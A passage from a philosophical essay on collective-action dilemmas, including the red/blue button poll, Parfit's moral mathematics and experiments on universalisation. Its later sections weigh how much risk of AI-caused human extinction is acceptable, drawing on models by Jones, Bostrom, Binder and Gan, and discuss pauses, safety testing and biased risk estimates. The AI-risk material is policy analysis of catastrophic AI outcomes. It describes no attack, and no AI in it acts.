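In his unfinished paper *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit argued that act consequentialists don't need this new theory. He distinguished what is objectively right, given all the facts, from what is subjectively right, given what a person has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are together in one of two flooding shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft, and closing the second saves all ten if they are in the other. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that closing one of the others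 would save all ten. Regan's objection concerns objective rightness, so it doesn't affect the advice people actually follow. For the clan, Parfit could add that the group acted wrongly although each member acted rightly. He saw nothing strange in that, since a group can be strong even when each member is weak.

He also expected two act consequentialists in Whiff and Poof's position to manage well enough, because each would predict that the other would aim for the one outcome that stands out as best. But the outcome that stands out isn't always the best. In another of Parfit's cases, two rescuers must pick the same one of three plans without communicating. One plan saves nine people, and each of the other two saves ten. They should pick the plan that saves nine, since it is the only one they can expect to agree on. The clan might likewise do best by staying at home and losing two people, if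 that is what everyone expects.

This is convincing for two people who know they hold the same theory, but less so for ten relatives of different temperaments. Act consequentialism requires Ana to act on a forecast but doesn't supply one, so an equally conscientious relative could expect something different and rightly paint a spear the other colour.

### What if everyone did the same?

Universalising means judging a choice by what would happen if everyone made it. It is a natural response to the excuse that one vote hardly matters, and Immanuel Kant built a moral theory on a version of it. The simple version doesn't help people choose between the buttons, because everyone is saved if all vote for the same button, whichever it is.

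Agarwal suggests a more useful version, which is to ask which policy would be best if most competent adults adopted it. This allows for people who don't adopt the policy, and so favours blue, because a blue majority tolerates more mistakes. The blue rule does better whenever more than half the population can be relied on to follow a rule.

If only 40 people out of 100 follow the blue rule, though, those 40 die. Parfit objected that tests of this kind ignore what other people will actually do, which can be disastrous. A defender of universalising can answer that people teach norms in advance, so they should choose norms that still work when some people misunderstand them. Such tolerance is one of the qualities Agarwal looks for in a norm. This answer gives a good reason to bring people up to press blue, but a much weaker reason to press blue among strangers who were not brought up that way.

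The clan's situation also shows a drawback of the blue rule that is hard to see in a single vote. If the Aurans march whenever a few of them insist, two hotheads can call out the whole clan every year. Under a rule of staying at home, people would die at first, but the hotheads would not have this power.

People do reason this way about thresholds, whether or not they should. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A powerful new hook goes on sale. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the other 19 had no interest in it, 76 per cent of participants said John could use it. When all 19 wanted to use it but held back for the sake of the fish, only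 44 per cent said he could.

John's hook does no harm in either version. The participants seem to have considered what would happen if everyone who wanted the hook felt free to use it, which is different from everyone actually using it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it would be absurd to condemn dentists for that reason. Most people don't want to be dentists, so everyone can safely be free to become one.

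A second experiment tested whether participants were just deferring to the disapproval of John's neighbours. Every neighbour was attracted by the hook but refused to use it out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When overuse would destroy the fish, 51 per cent of participants accepted John's using it, compared with 93 per cent when no amount of use would do harm. The neighbours refused in both versions, so their refusal can't explain the difference. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wouldn't suffer if the fish died out. Participants were still much less willing to excuse him when many others shared his interest, so they weren't considering only whether his plan would backfire on him.

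Not everyone reasons like this. When Levine and colleagues gave the same people six versions with different numbers of interested neighbours, 55 per cent always accepted John's act and 18 per cent never did. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer. MIT News reports that the researchers found this kind of reasoning in children as young as four.

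The same test gives an odd result for the buttons. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, everyone who wants to press red feels free to do so. Pressing red is then acceptable if 30 people want to, because nobody dies, but wrong if 60 want to, because the other 40 die. On YouGov's figures, it would be acceptable. Anyone who applies this test therefore needs a forecast just as much as an act consequentialist does.

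Levine and colleagues didn't expect universalising to explain judgments about coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, where everyone needs to act alike. The button dilemma is partly a problem of that kind. It also involves risking one's life, whereas John only has to give up some extra fish. The experiments help explain why "what if everyone did that?" comes readily to mind, but they give little support for choosing either button.

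### Who owes a rescue at the risk of their life?

A more direct argument for pressing blue starts from the duty to rescue. Kreuder introduces it with Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but will ruin a pair of shoes doing so. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must save the child, so morality can require a sacrifice that does not benefit the person making it. According to the argument, morality can also require pressing blue, because that may save people too.

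The obvious objection is that a life is worth more than a pair of shoes. On this view, pressing blue is *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, so people deserve credit for pressing blue but no blame for pressing red. Kreuder presents this as a reply open to defenders of red, and adds that defenders of blue can point to the billions of lives that may be at stake.

Someone who presses blue usually risks death rather than choosing it, so the size of the risk matters. Suppose Ana expects 65 per cent of the world to press blue, give or take five points. If she presses blue, she has about a 1 in 740 chance of dying and saves 0.044 strangers on average. That ratio of risk to lives saved is the same as accepting a 3 per cent chance of death to save one stranger for certain. Most people would admire someone who took that risk, and few would condemn someone who refused it. So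 pressing blue for the sake of strangers seems to go beyond duty, even when blue is likely to win.

Pressing blue isn't admirable either if Ana is confident that blue will lose, because she would only add to the deaths. Her relatives might even press blue for her sake and die with her.

A permission to put oneself first also applies only to the person who bears the cost. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, calls such permissions "agent-relative". He thinks that when helping either of two strangers would cost us nothing, we ought to relieve one stranger's agony before the other's minor pain. An elder of Clan Auran who decides whether the others march, but is too frail to go with them, therefore can't cite personal danger as a reason to refuse. She has to weigh the lives of the people she sends against those of the people she could save.

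Critics of blue also object that the people who need rescuing put themselves in danger, which is the point of Soave's comparison with hikers in quicksand. This objection is strongest when few people press blue. If two people out of ten press blue, everyone would have lived if those two had pressed red or if four of the red-pressers had pressed blue. If four people press blue, it would have been enough for two red-pressers to switch.

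The usual reply is that not everyone who presses blue chooses the danger. One comment on *Red vs blue* argues that if the buttons were real, some people would certainly press the wrong one, so everyone should press blue to protect them. The commenter would press red in an ideal world without accidents. If one person in a hundred made a mistake, 80 million people worldwide would press blue without meaning to, and they would have as strong a claim to help as the child in the pond.

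The word "always" is too strong. Rescuing those 80 million people would take about four billion more blue presses, and an attempt that fell just short would kill billions instead of millions. A lifeguard has no duty to attempt a rescue that will almost certainly drown both lifeguard and swimmer, even if the swimmer did nothing wrong. Accidental blue presses give people a strong reason to aim for a blue majority if one is within reach, but very little reason to press blue otherwise.

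Some people press blue by accident and some recklessly, but many do it out of trust or love. The hotheads of Clan Auran want a war, and Ana may feel that she owes them little. But the cousin knows the danger and marches anyway, so that a grieving sister won't face it alone. If Ana refuses to help anyone who chose to march, she abandons the cousin along with the hotheads. Being at fault may weaken a person's claim to be saved, but it doesn't remove it. Rescue teams go out for climbers who ignored the forecast, and most people think they should.

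### Is pressing red a way of killing?

Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die. If they are right, it matters whether someone who presses red kills people or lets them die. Danger to one's own life is a good excuse for failing to rescue a stranger, but a poor one for killing a stranger.

If Ana stays at home, it is fairly clear that she fails to help the marchers and that Clan Irgentum kills them. The buttons are harder to classify because everyone has to press one. But suppose people could abstain, and blue still needed more than half of the whole population. Abstaining would then affect other people exactly as pressing red does, which is a reason to see pressing red as a refusal to help.

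Going to the switch in the device version looks much more like killing than pressing red does, because the machine stays off unless people go and start it. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can therefore consistently press red but refuse to go to the switch, even if they expect the same number of deaths in both cases. An act consequentialist with the same expectation can't treat the two cases differently, because on that view only outcomes count.

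A person at the switch might argue that the machine would have started without them. Parfit (1984) discussed this excuse in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did. If we consider only the effects of each act by itself, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

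Parfit then defined the set as the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That includes both gunmen but leaves out the dancer Fred Astaire, because acting differently would not have helped in his case. The definition works less well for the device. Suppose the device needs five people out of ten, seven go to the switch, and the three who stay away die. The device would not have started if any three of the seven had also stayed away. There are 35 such groups of three, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit acknowledged the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

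Dividing up the deaths, so that each of the seven is responsible for three sevenths of a death, doesn't help either. Parfit tested this kind of division on two rescues. In the first, four people's weight on a platform will save a hundred trapped miners. Four people are already going, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If the rescuers share the credit equally, the fifth gets credit for saving 20 people by joining, which seems better than saving ten. But the miners would have lived anyway, and the ten die needlessly. In the second, the mission will fail unless the rescuer joins, but the rescuer could save 50 people elsewhere. An equal share of the credit for the mission is only 25, so on this reasoning the rescuer goes elsewhere and a hundred people die. In both cases, the rescuer should consider how much difference their choice makes to the total number of people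 saved.

These two lines of thought are hard to reconcile, because the gunmen seem to be guilty for taking part, yet the fifth rescuer gets no credit for doing so. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses the philosopher Ben Eggleston's charge of inconsistency.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind and thought that the gunmen together acted wrongly in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually. Blame depends instead on what each person intended and had reason to believe. If each gunman meant to kill and didn't know about the other, both deserve the full blame for attempted murder. If they planned it together, each did wrong in agreeing to it, because the agreement made the other more likely to shoot.

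This distinguishes more finely between degrees of complicity, the guilt of people who take part in a wrong with others. Someone who knows the machine will start anyway, and goes to the switch only to survive, shortens nobody's life. Someone who thinks exactly four others may be going risks being the fifth person, who starts it. Someone who talks their friends into going does something worse than either, because they make the killing more likely. The same distinctions apply to people who press red. A person who quietly presses red in a vote that blue has no chance of winning bears little blame, but a person who campaigns for red in a close vote may cause many deaths.

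### When one act seems too small to matter

In the button dilemma, a single press at the threshold decides the outcome, but other harms build up so gradually that no single act seems to matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagined thousands of factories that scatter poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule makes no difference to anyone's health, yet the factories together make many people ill. It seems each owner could truthfully say that closing one factory would help nobody.

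Kagan denied that each owner's act makes no difference. Part of his case concerns what he called triggering cases. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post on his paper, explains them using chicken sales. A shop may not react to one sale, but every so often one more sale triggers a larger order. If the chance of triggering it is 1 in *N* and the order is for *N* chickens, each purchase leads to one chicken's death on average. The *N*s cancel, which is also why the size of the population doesn't matter in the case of the buttons.

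Budolfson rejects this reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). The small chance of making a difference is offset by the size of that difference only if a customer is as likely to be at the trigger point as anywhere else. A shop that routinely throws away unsold meat might order the same amount whatever one customer does. Similarly, a voter who is sure of a landslide has little reason to expect one vote to change the result.

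In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses choices that would prevent serious harm if enough people made them, although no single choice seems to make a difference. In her earlier reply to Kagan, she questioned whether there must always be a single contribution that triggers the outcome. For example, smoke darkens the sky gradually, and there may be no particle that turns a bright day into a gloomy one. She suggests that people can help bring about a result without individually making a difference, as long as their contribution isn't superfluous. Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute in this way but denies that this gives them an obligation, and places the responsibility on the group as a whole.

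One of Parfit's examples counts against excusing individuals so easily. A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men are suffering from thirst in a desert. If everyone pours their water into a cart, the men will share it equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, nobody has a reason to pour, and the men go thirsty.

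Parfit first explained the duty to pour by what the thousand people do together. He held that each should contribute if they believe that enough others will. This principle is of little help to Ana, because she doesn't know whether enough others will march. Parfit later gave a simpler explanation, which is that a thousandth of a pint for each of a thousand men adds up to a pint, so pouring a pint into the cart is as good as carrying it to one man.

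Parfit supported this with the case of the Harmless Torturers, each of whom presses a button that adds an unnoticeable amount of pain for every one of many victims. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) examines his earlier claim that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together. In the 1988 paper, Parfit imagined a newcomer who finds the machines already half-charged, either by other torturers or by lightning. Pressing the button adds the same pain in both cases, and Parfit thought it equally wrong. If he was right, joining a harmful group isn't wrong in itself, and the wrong lies in the extra harm, however small each victim's share.

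The buttons, the march and the device all have a sharp threshold, so we can reason from expected effects without settling whether pain can grow unnoticeably. That dispute matters more for a harmful system that runs down gradually as people stop using it. A person who gives up such a system does a little good even if nobody else follows, and usually makes only a modest sacrifice. A duty to act is therefore easier to defend there than in the button dilemma, where acting alone is fatal and achieves nothing.

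### Character, and refusing the choice

Some people judge a red press less by its effects than by the sort of person who would make it. Kreuder puts this argument in terms of virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. A red-presser may be callous about other people's lives, or cynical about whether others will help. But Aristotle described a virtue as a middle way between two vices, and a blue-presser may have the opposite fault. It is cowardly to stand by while a thief snatches an old woman's purse, but reckless to charge at him once he has drawn a gun. Pressing blue might be similarly reckless if it risks a life for a tiny improvement in other people's chances.

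It is difficult to judge people's character from their choice because forecasts affect it as much as values do. Two people who care equally about their neighbours will press different buttons if only one of them expects a blue majority. One commenter on *Red vs blue* called red selfish, and another replied that even an altruist has no reason to die for nothing when most people are going to choose red. A person's reasons are better evidence of character. Ana might stay at home because she has worked out that the march will fail or because she never thought about the marchers, and her spear would be red either way.

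The way an act is described can also affect how we judge a person's character, even when it makes no difference to the harm. Parfit compared a bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds with a soldier who kills them with a bayonet. He thought the soldier's act was no worse but the soldier's character was, because killing at close quarters takes more brutality. Similarly, someone who can calmly press a button marked "KILL" may be more callous than someone who presses a red one, even if both buttons do the same thing.

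Egoists reject the idea that anyone should be ready to die for strangers. In a podcast episode from the Ayn Rand Institute (2026), recorded on the day of Urban's poll, Robertas Bakula and Ben Bayer discussed the case for red, the case for blue and what they called "the false choice". They referred listeners to "The Ethics of Emergencies", an essay by the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. Rand argued that emergencies are a poor basis for ethics because people don't normally live in lifeboats. She thought it right to save a stranger only when the danger to yourself is small. She did not consider it a sacrifice to risk death for someone you love, because that person's life is part of your own happiness.

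Rand had a point that a rule for emergencies, such as one that suits a mad scientist's captives, may be a bad guide to paying taxes or choosing a career. But some people do face choices like the captives', such as workers who think a machine in their plant is dangerous, and calling the choice false doesn't help them make it.

On Rand's view, some of the clan may march. The cousin is right to go, because he or she loves the sister more than life itself. Ana may go too if she loves the cousin that much, but her going will protect the cousin only if enough others also go, so even an egoist in the cellar has to guess how many spears will be blue in the morning.

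## How much risk justifies giving up a system one benefits from?

Suppose Ana owns a machine that makes her life better but may kill her. Nobody else is in danger, and she can switch it off without anyone's help. She doesn't need to guess what other people will do, so her decision depends only on how likely the machine is to kill her and how much she would lose by giving it up.

Let *V*₀ be the value of the rest of her life without the machine and *V*₁ its value with the machine, and count death as zero. If the machine kills her at once with probability *p*, keeping it is worth (1 − *p*) × *V*₁ on average. Giving it up is worth *V*₀ for certain. Keeping it is better as long as *p* is below

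***p*\* = 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁**

| Value of life with the machine | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 5% higher | 4.8% |
| Twice as high | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 90% |
| 35 times as high | 97.1% |

These gains are measured by how much Ana values her life, which isn't the same as its length or her income. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. Someone who refuses the toss must value the extra years less than the ones they already expect.

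The difference is larger for money. A typical American figure for the value of a year of life is $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the machine lets Ana consume 6 per cent more for the rest of her life, she gains 0.06 of a year's consumption each year, and risks losing years that are each worth six times a year's consumption. The limit on the risk she takes is therefore about 1 per cent.

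### Why the answer depends on what extra money is worth

The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as the 10 per cent growth is more than the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, people should switch the AI off when the value reaches 10.

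When to stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In that case, it's time to stop once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance that AI kills everyone during those years is 33 per cent.

When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much benefit as the one before. People should stop once consumption has risen by 57 per cent, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the comparison becomes 10 against 12, and they should never start, for either value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model can show which assumptions affect the decision, but not what the decision should be.

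In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once when people adopt the AI. He calculates the largest risk worth taking by comparing life with and without the AI, the same method used for Ana's limit.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
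| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1 per cent is surprisingly low for a gamble on unlimited wealth. It is low because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. If a year at today's standard of living is worth 6, a year with twice the consumption is worth 6.5, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. Ana's formula gives 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Jones's figure is half that because he assumes living standards would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which would provide half the gain anyway.

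Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does. In the columns with longer lives, AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra money is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty, but extra years don't lose value in this way. Someone who thinks AI will double their lifespan could therefore accept a risk of more than one in four, while someone who thinks it will mainly make people richer should accept only a few per cent, unless they believe γ is close to 1.

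People can also disagree about AI because they differ in wealth. Jones points out that people in poor countries have more to gain from higher consumption, so they should be more willing to take the risk than people who are already comfortable.

Jones's second model offers only a choice between using the AI and never using it, though he acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the work to include pauses for safety research in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. He later found a mistake in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and the corrected code shows that a pause is best in some of the cases.

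### Paying to make the system safer

Ana might also be able to pay for repairs. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a society should be willing to pay. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over the next twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

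In an early version of the paper, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The comparison makes his figures look less extravagant, but a lockdown affects infections fairly directly, whereas nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI safety research reduces the danger. If the spending only halved a 1 per cent risk, it would be worth at most $50,000 per person.

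### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. He surprised many readers by calculating, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that people alive today might gain from accepting a high risk of extinction to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because 170,000 people already die every day.

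His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. The largest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

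The 97 per cent figure depends on weighting a year in the distant future the same as next year. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. The table shows the best delay for a few of his cases, with no discounting of the future. The yearly reductions are proportional, so a 10 per cent cut lowers a 50 per cent risk to 45 per cent.

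| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These delays come from weighing the fall in risk against the chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But people also have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 80 per cent chance of success. That is a loss of about 2 points as well, so only a short delay is worthwhile. If the risk is 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses only 1.25. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 9.4 years it equals the loss. The remaining risk of killing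 everyone is then about 19 per cent, which is still very large.

In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once a superintelligent system exists but isn't yet in wide use, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could come too early, drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban. He also denies that the calculations alone support any particular policy.

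Critics mostly objected to what the calculation leaves out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he doesn't consider the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the future.

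That reply is a fair description of public spending. But people can care less about future people and still care a good deal about whether there will be any, and the model gives that concern no weight. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones makes the same assumption in his models and notes that many people feel the two are different.

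The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of humanity should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. A patient can consent to an operation, but nobody has asked the world's population to consent to this risk. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Ana may gamble with her own life when the odds suit her. But if the machine could also kill her neighbours, her formula would not entitle her to run it, even if every one of them stood to gain on average.

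### Counting future generations

Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another 100,000 years at its present size. People not yet born would then live a total of about 100,000 years for each person alive today. If those years count equally, and going without superintelligence would not affect them, Bostrom's limit falls from 97 per cent to 1 − 100,040/101,400, or about 1.3 per cent.

The best delay also becomes much longer, because the deaths of some of today's people before the launch no longer count for much against waiting. The main danger of waiting is that something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4. By then the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent.

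Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concluded that people who cared only about their own survival should accept larger risks. This result is uncomfortable because the people who decide when to launch an AI may be thinking mainly of themselves.

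Concern for the future can also favour taking the risk. When Jones gives later years more weight, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI lengthens lives, because all future generations would enjoy the longer lives too. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent.

The 91 per cent figure depends on refusal being permanent. In Jones's model, a society that turns AI down never gets the longer lives by other means. If it could build a safer AI fifty years later, almost all future generations would benefit anyway, and the case for a huge gamble would disappear. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

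A government that gave full weight to every future life would have to accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think a democracy therefore cannot use the argument from future lives. They argue that it also doesn't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

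### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose Ana's machine is the one that lets her consume 6 per cent more, so her limit is about a 1 per cent chance of death. One engineer tells her the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her, and another says 1 in 10. If she trusts them equally, she should average their estimates, which gives about 5 per cent, and switch the machine off. She would be justified in keeping it only if she thought there was less than about a 1 in 11 chance that the second engineer was the one who was right. Finding the lower estimate more convincing isn't enough, because nearly all of the average comes from the higher one.

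For a single gamble, only the average risk matters, but for a recurring danger, the spread of possible risks matters too. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 20 per cent risk of death every year. The average risk in the first year is 10 per cent. Ana's chance of surviving ten years is 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the risk were known to be 10 per cent every year. If she does survive, she can be 90 per cent confident that the machine is safe. But continuing to use the machine is a terrible way to test it, because the only clear evidence of danger would be her death.

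Some people reject averaging when the estimates are little better than guesses. They prefer a precautionary rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under that rule, Ana would give up any machine that could kill her, however unlikely that was.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precautions. If Ana's machine also heats her house, switching it off in January could kill her too. Bostrom makes a similar point with his comparison to surgery, since doing without superintelligence also leads to deaths.

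Weaker versions avoid this problem. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much to give up. A rule aimed only at human extinction would not forbid both options in the case of AI, because ordinary deaths, however many, don't end humanity. It would still need a minimum probability, or the slightest chance of extinction would be enough to ban anything.

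One proposed limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has suggested that each leading AI company be allowed to create at most a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator could promise both to keep risk below a ceiling of about this size and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Putting all of a company's computing power into that research would bring the danger down to the ceiling in about 17 months, assuming the research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply.

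Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay brings the total to 30 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured its productivity. Gan's ceiling doesn't forbid everything, but it is stricter than averaging because the guarantee has to hold for the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

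### When a pause is worth its cost

Ana can switch the machine back on if she turns it off, but her death would be permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this difference gives people a reason to delay an irreversible step while they are still learning about its consequences.

For example, the rest of Ana's life might consist of two equal periods, each worth 50 to her without the machine and 58 with it. The machine has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, in which case it kills her as soon as she runs it. Her limit for running it in both periods is 1 − 100/116, or about 14 per cent. The risk is below that limit, so by the formula she should run it.

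| Ana's plan | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine up for good | 50 + 50 | 100 |
| Run it in both periods | 0.9 × (58 + 58) | 104.4 |
| Pause for one period, learn nothing, then run it | 50 + 0.9 × 58 | 102.2 |
| Pause for one period while a test reveals any fault | 50 + 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 50 | 107.2 |

If she learns nothing during a pause, pausing is worse than running the machine at once, because she loses a period's benefit and then takes the same risk. If she can test the machine during the pause, pausing is the best plan. If the machine is faulty, she finds out in time and still has the second period, which is worth 50. The chance of a fault is 10 per cent, so the information is worth 5 on average, and she loses only 2.2 by delaying.

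Pausing for an imperfect test is worthwhile if the test never raises a false alarm and would detect a faulty machine more than 44 per cent of the time. But the test is worth nothing if Ana would run the machine whatever the result. Pausing also has no advantage if she can never restart the machine afterwards, because it is then the same as giving the machine up.

In Bostrom's model of AI with safety tests, a launch rule that depends on the evidence likewise does better than a date fixed in advance. The risk at the start is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results make it reasonable to launch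 sooner.

The argument for pausing is weaker when the pause also does permanent harm. A patient who dies during the pause can't benefit from a later cure. And there may always be another test to run, so a pause meant to provide information can go on after it stops providing any. Ana can guard against this by deciding beforehand which results would lead her to restart the machine.

### Why people who profit may underestimate the danger

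Someone who gains more from a system can reasonably accept a larger risk to their own life. But the gain is no reason to think the system is less likely to kill them. Motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence their beliefs, would make them confuse these two judgments.

A small error in estimating the annual risk can lead people to accept a large chance of extinction. In Jones's first model with γ at 1, people should never start using AI if the annual risk is 2 per cent. If they mistake this risk for 1 per cent, they will use AI for 40 years, with a 55 per cent chance of extinction.

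In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how self-interest affects people's judgments. Pairs of students read the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident and played the two sides. Before negotiating, they privately predicted how much a judge would award, and accurate predictions earned a bonus. The students playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more on average than those playing the defendant. When students read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap was about $6,900. So having a stake seems to affect how people read evidence, even when they are paid to be accurate.

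An experiment with electric shocks is closer to Ana's situation. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive a shock. People were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, especially when they were hard to make out. The evidence about a new technology is usually much harder to interpret than a pattern on a screen.

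When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, two of which ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. The managers had an interest in keeping the flights going, but they also knew less about the hardware, so self-interest may not explain the whole difference.

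The evidence about AI leaders is weaker. Häggström worries that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is highly motivated to press ahead, more by glory and ambition than by money, and that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. That suspicion is plausible, but it concerns one man and isn't a measurement of bias. People who already think AI is fairly safe are more likely to join an AI company, so low risk estimates among its staff wouldn't prove that their jobs had changed their minds. Critics of AI can have a stake too, if they have built their reputations on predicting disaster.

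A person's motive to misjudge a risk is a good reason to have somebody else estimate it, even though it doesn't show that the person is wrong. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would judge whether a company was within its monthly limit. The lawsuit experiment suggests that the assessors should study the evidence before they have any stake in the answer. That would be hard to arrange if the company chose and paid them.

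## Is stopping AI the same kind of problem?

Ana could switch off her own machine without asking anyone. A company or government that stops building a dangerous AI has less control over the outcome, because others may carry on. Its best choice depends partly on what it expects them to do, as in the button problem, though the two problems differ in several ways.

| Feature | Button dilemma | Developers or states deciding whether to stop |
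|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if too few stop | Only those who pressed blue | Everyone, including those who carried on |
| How many must stop | More than half | Perhaps all of them |
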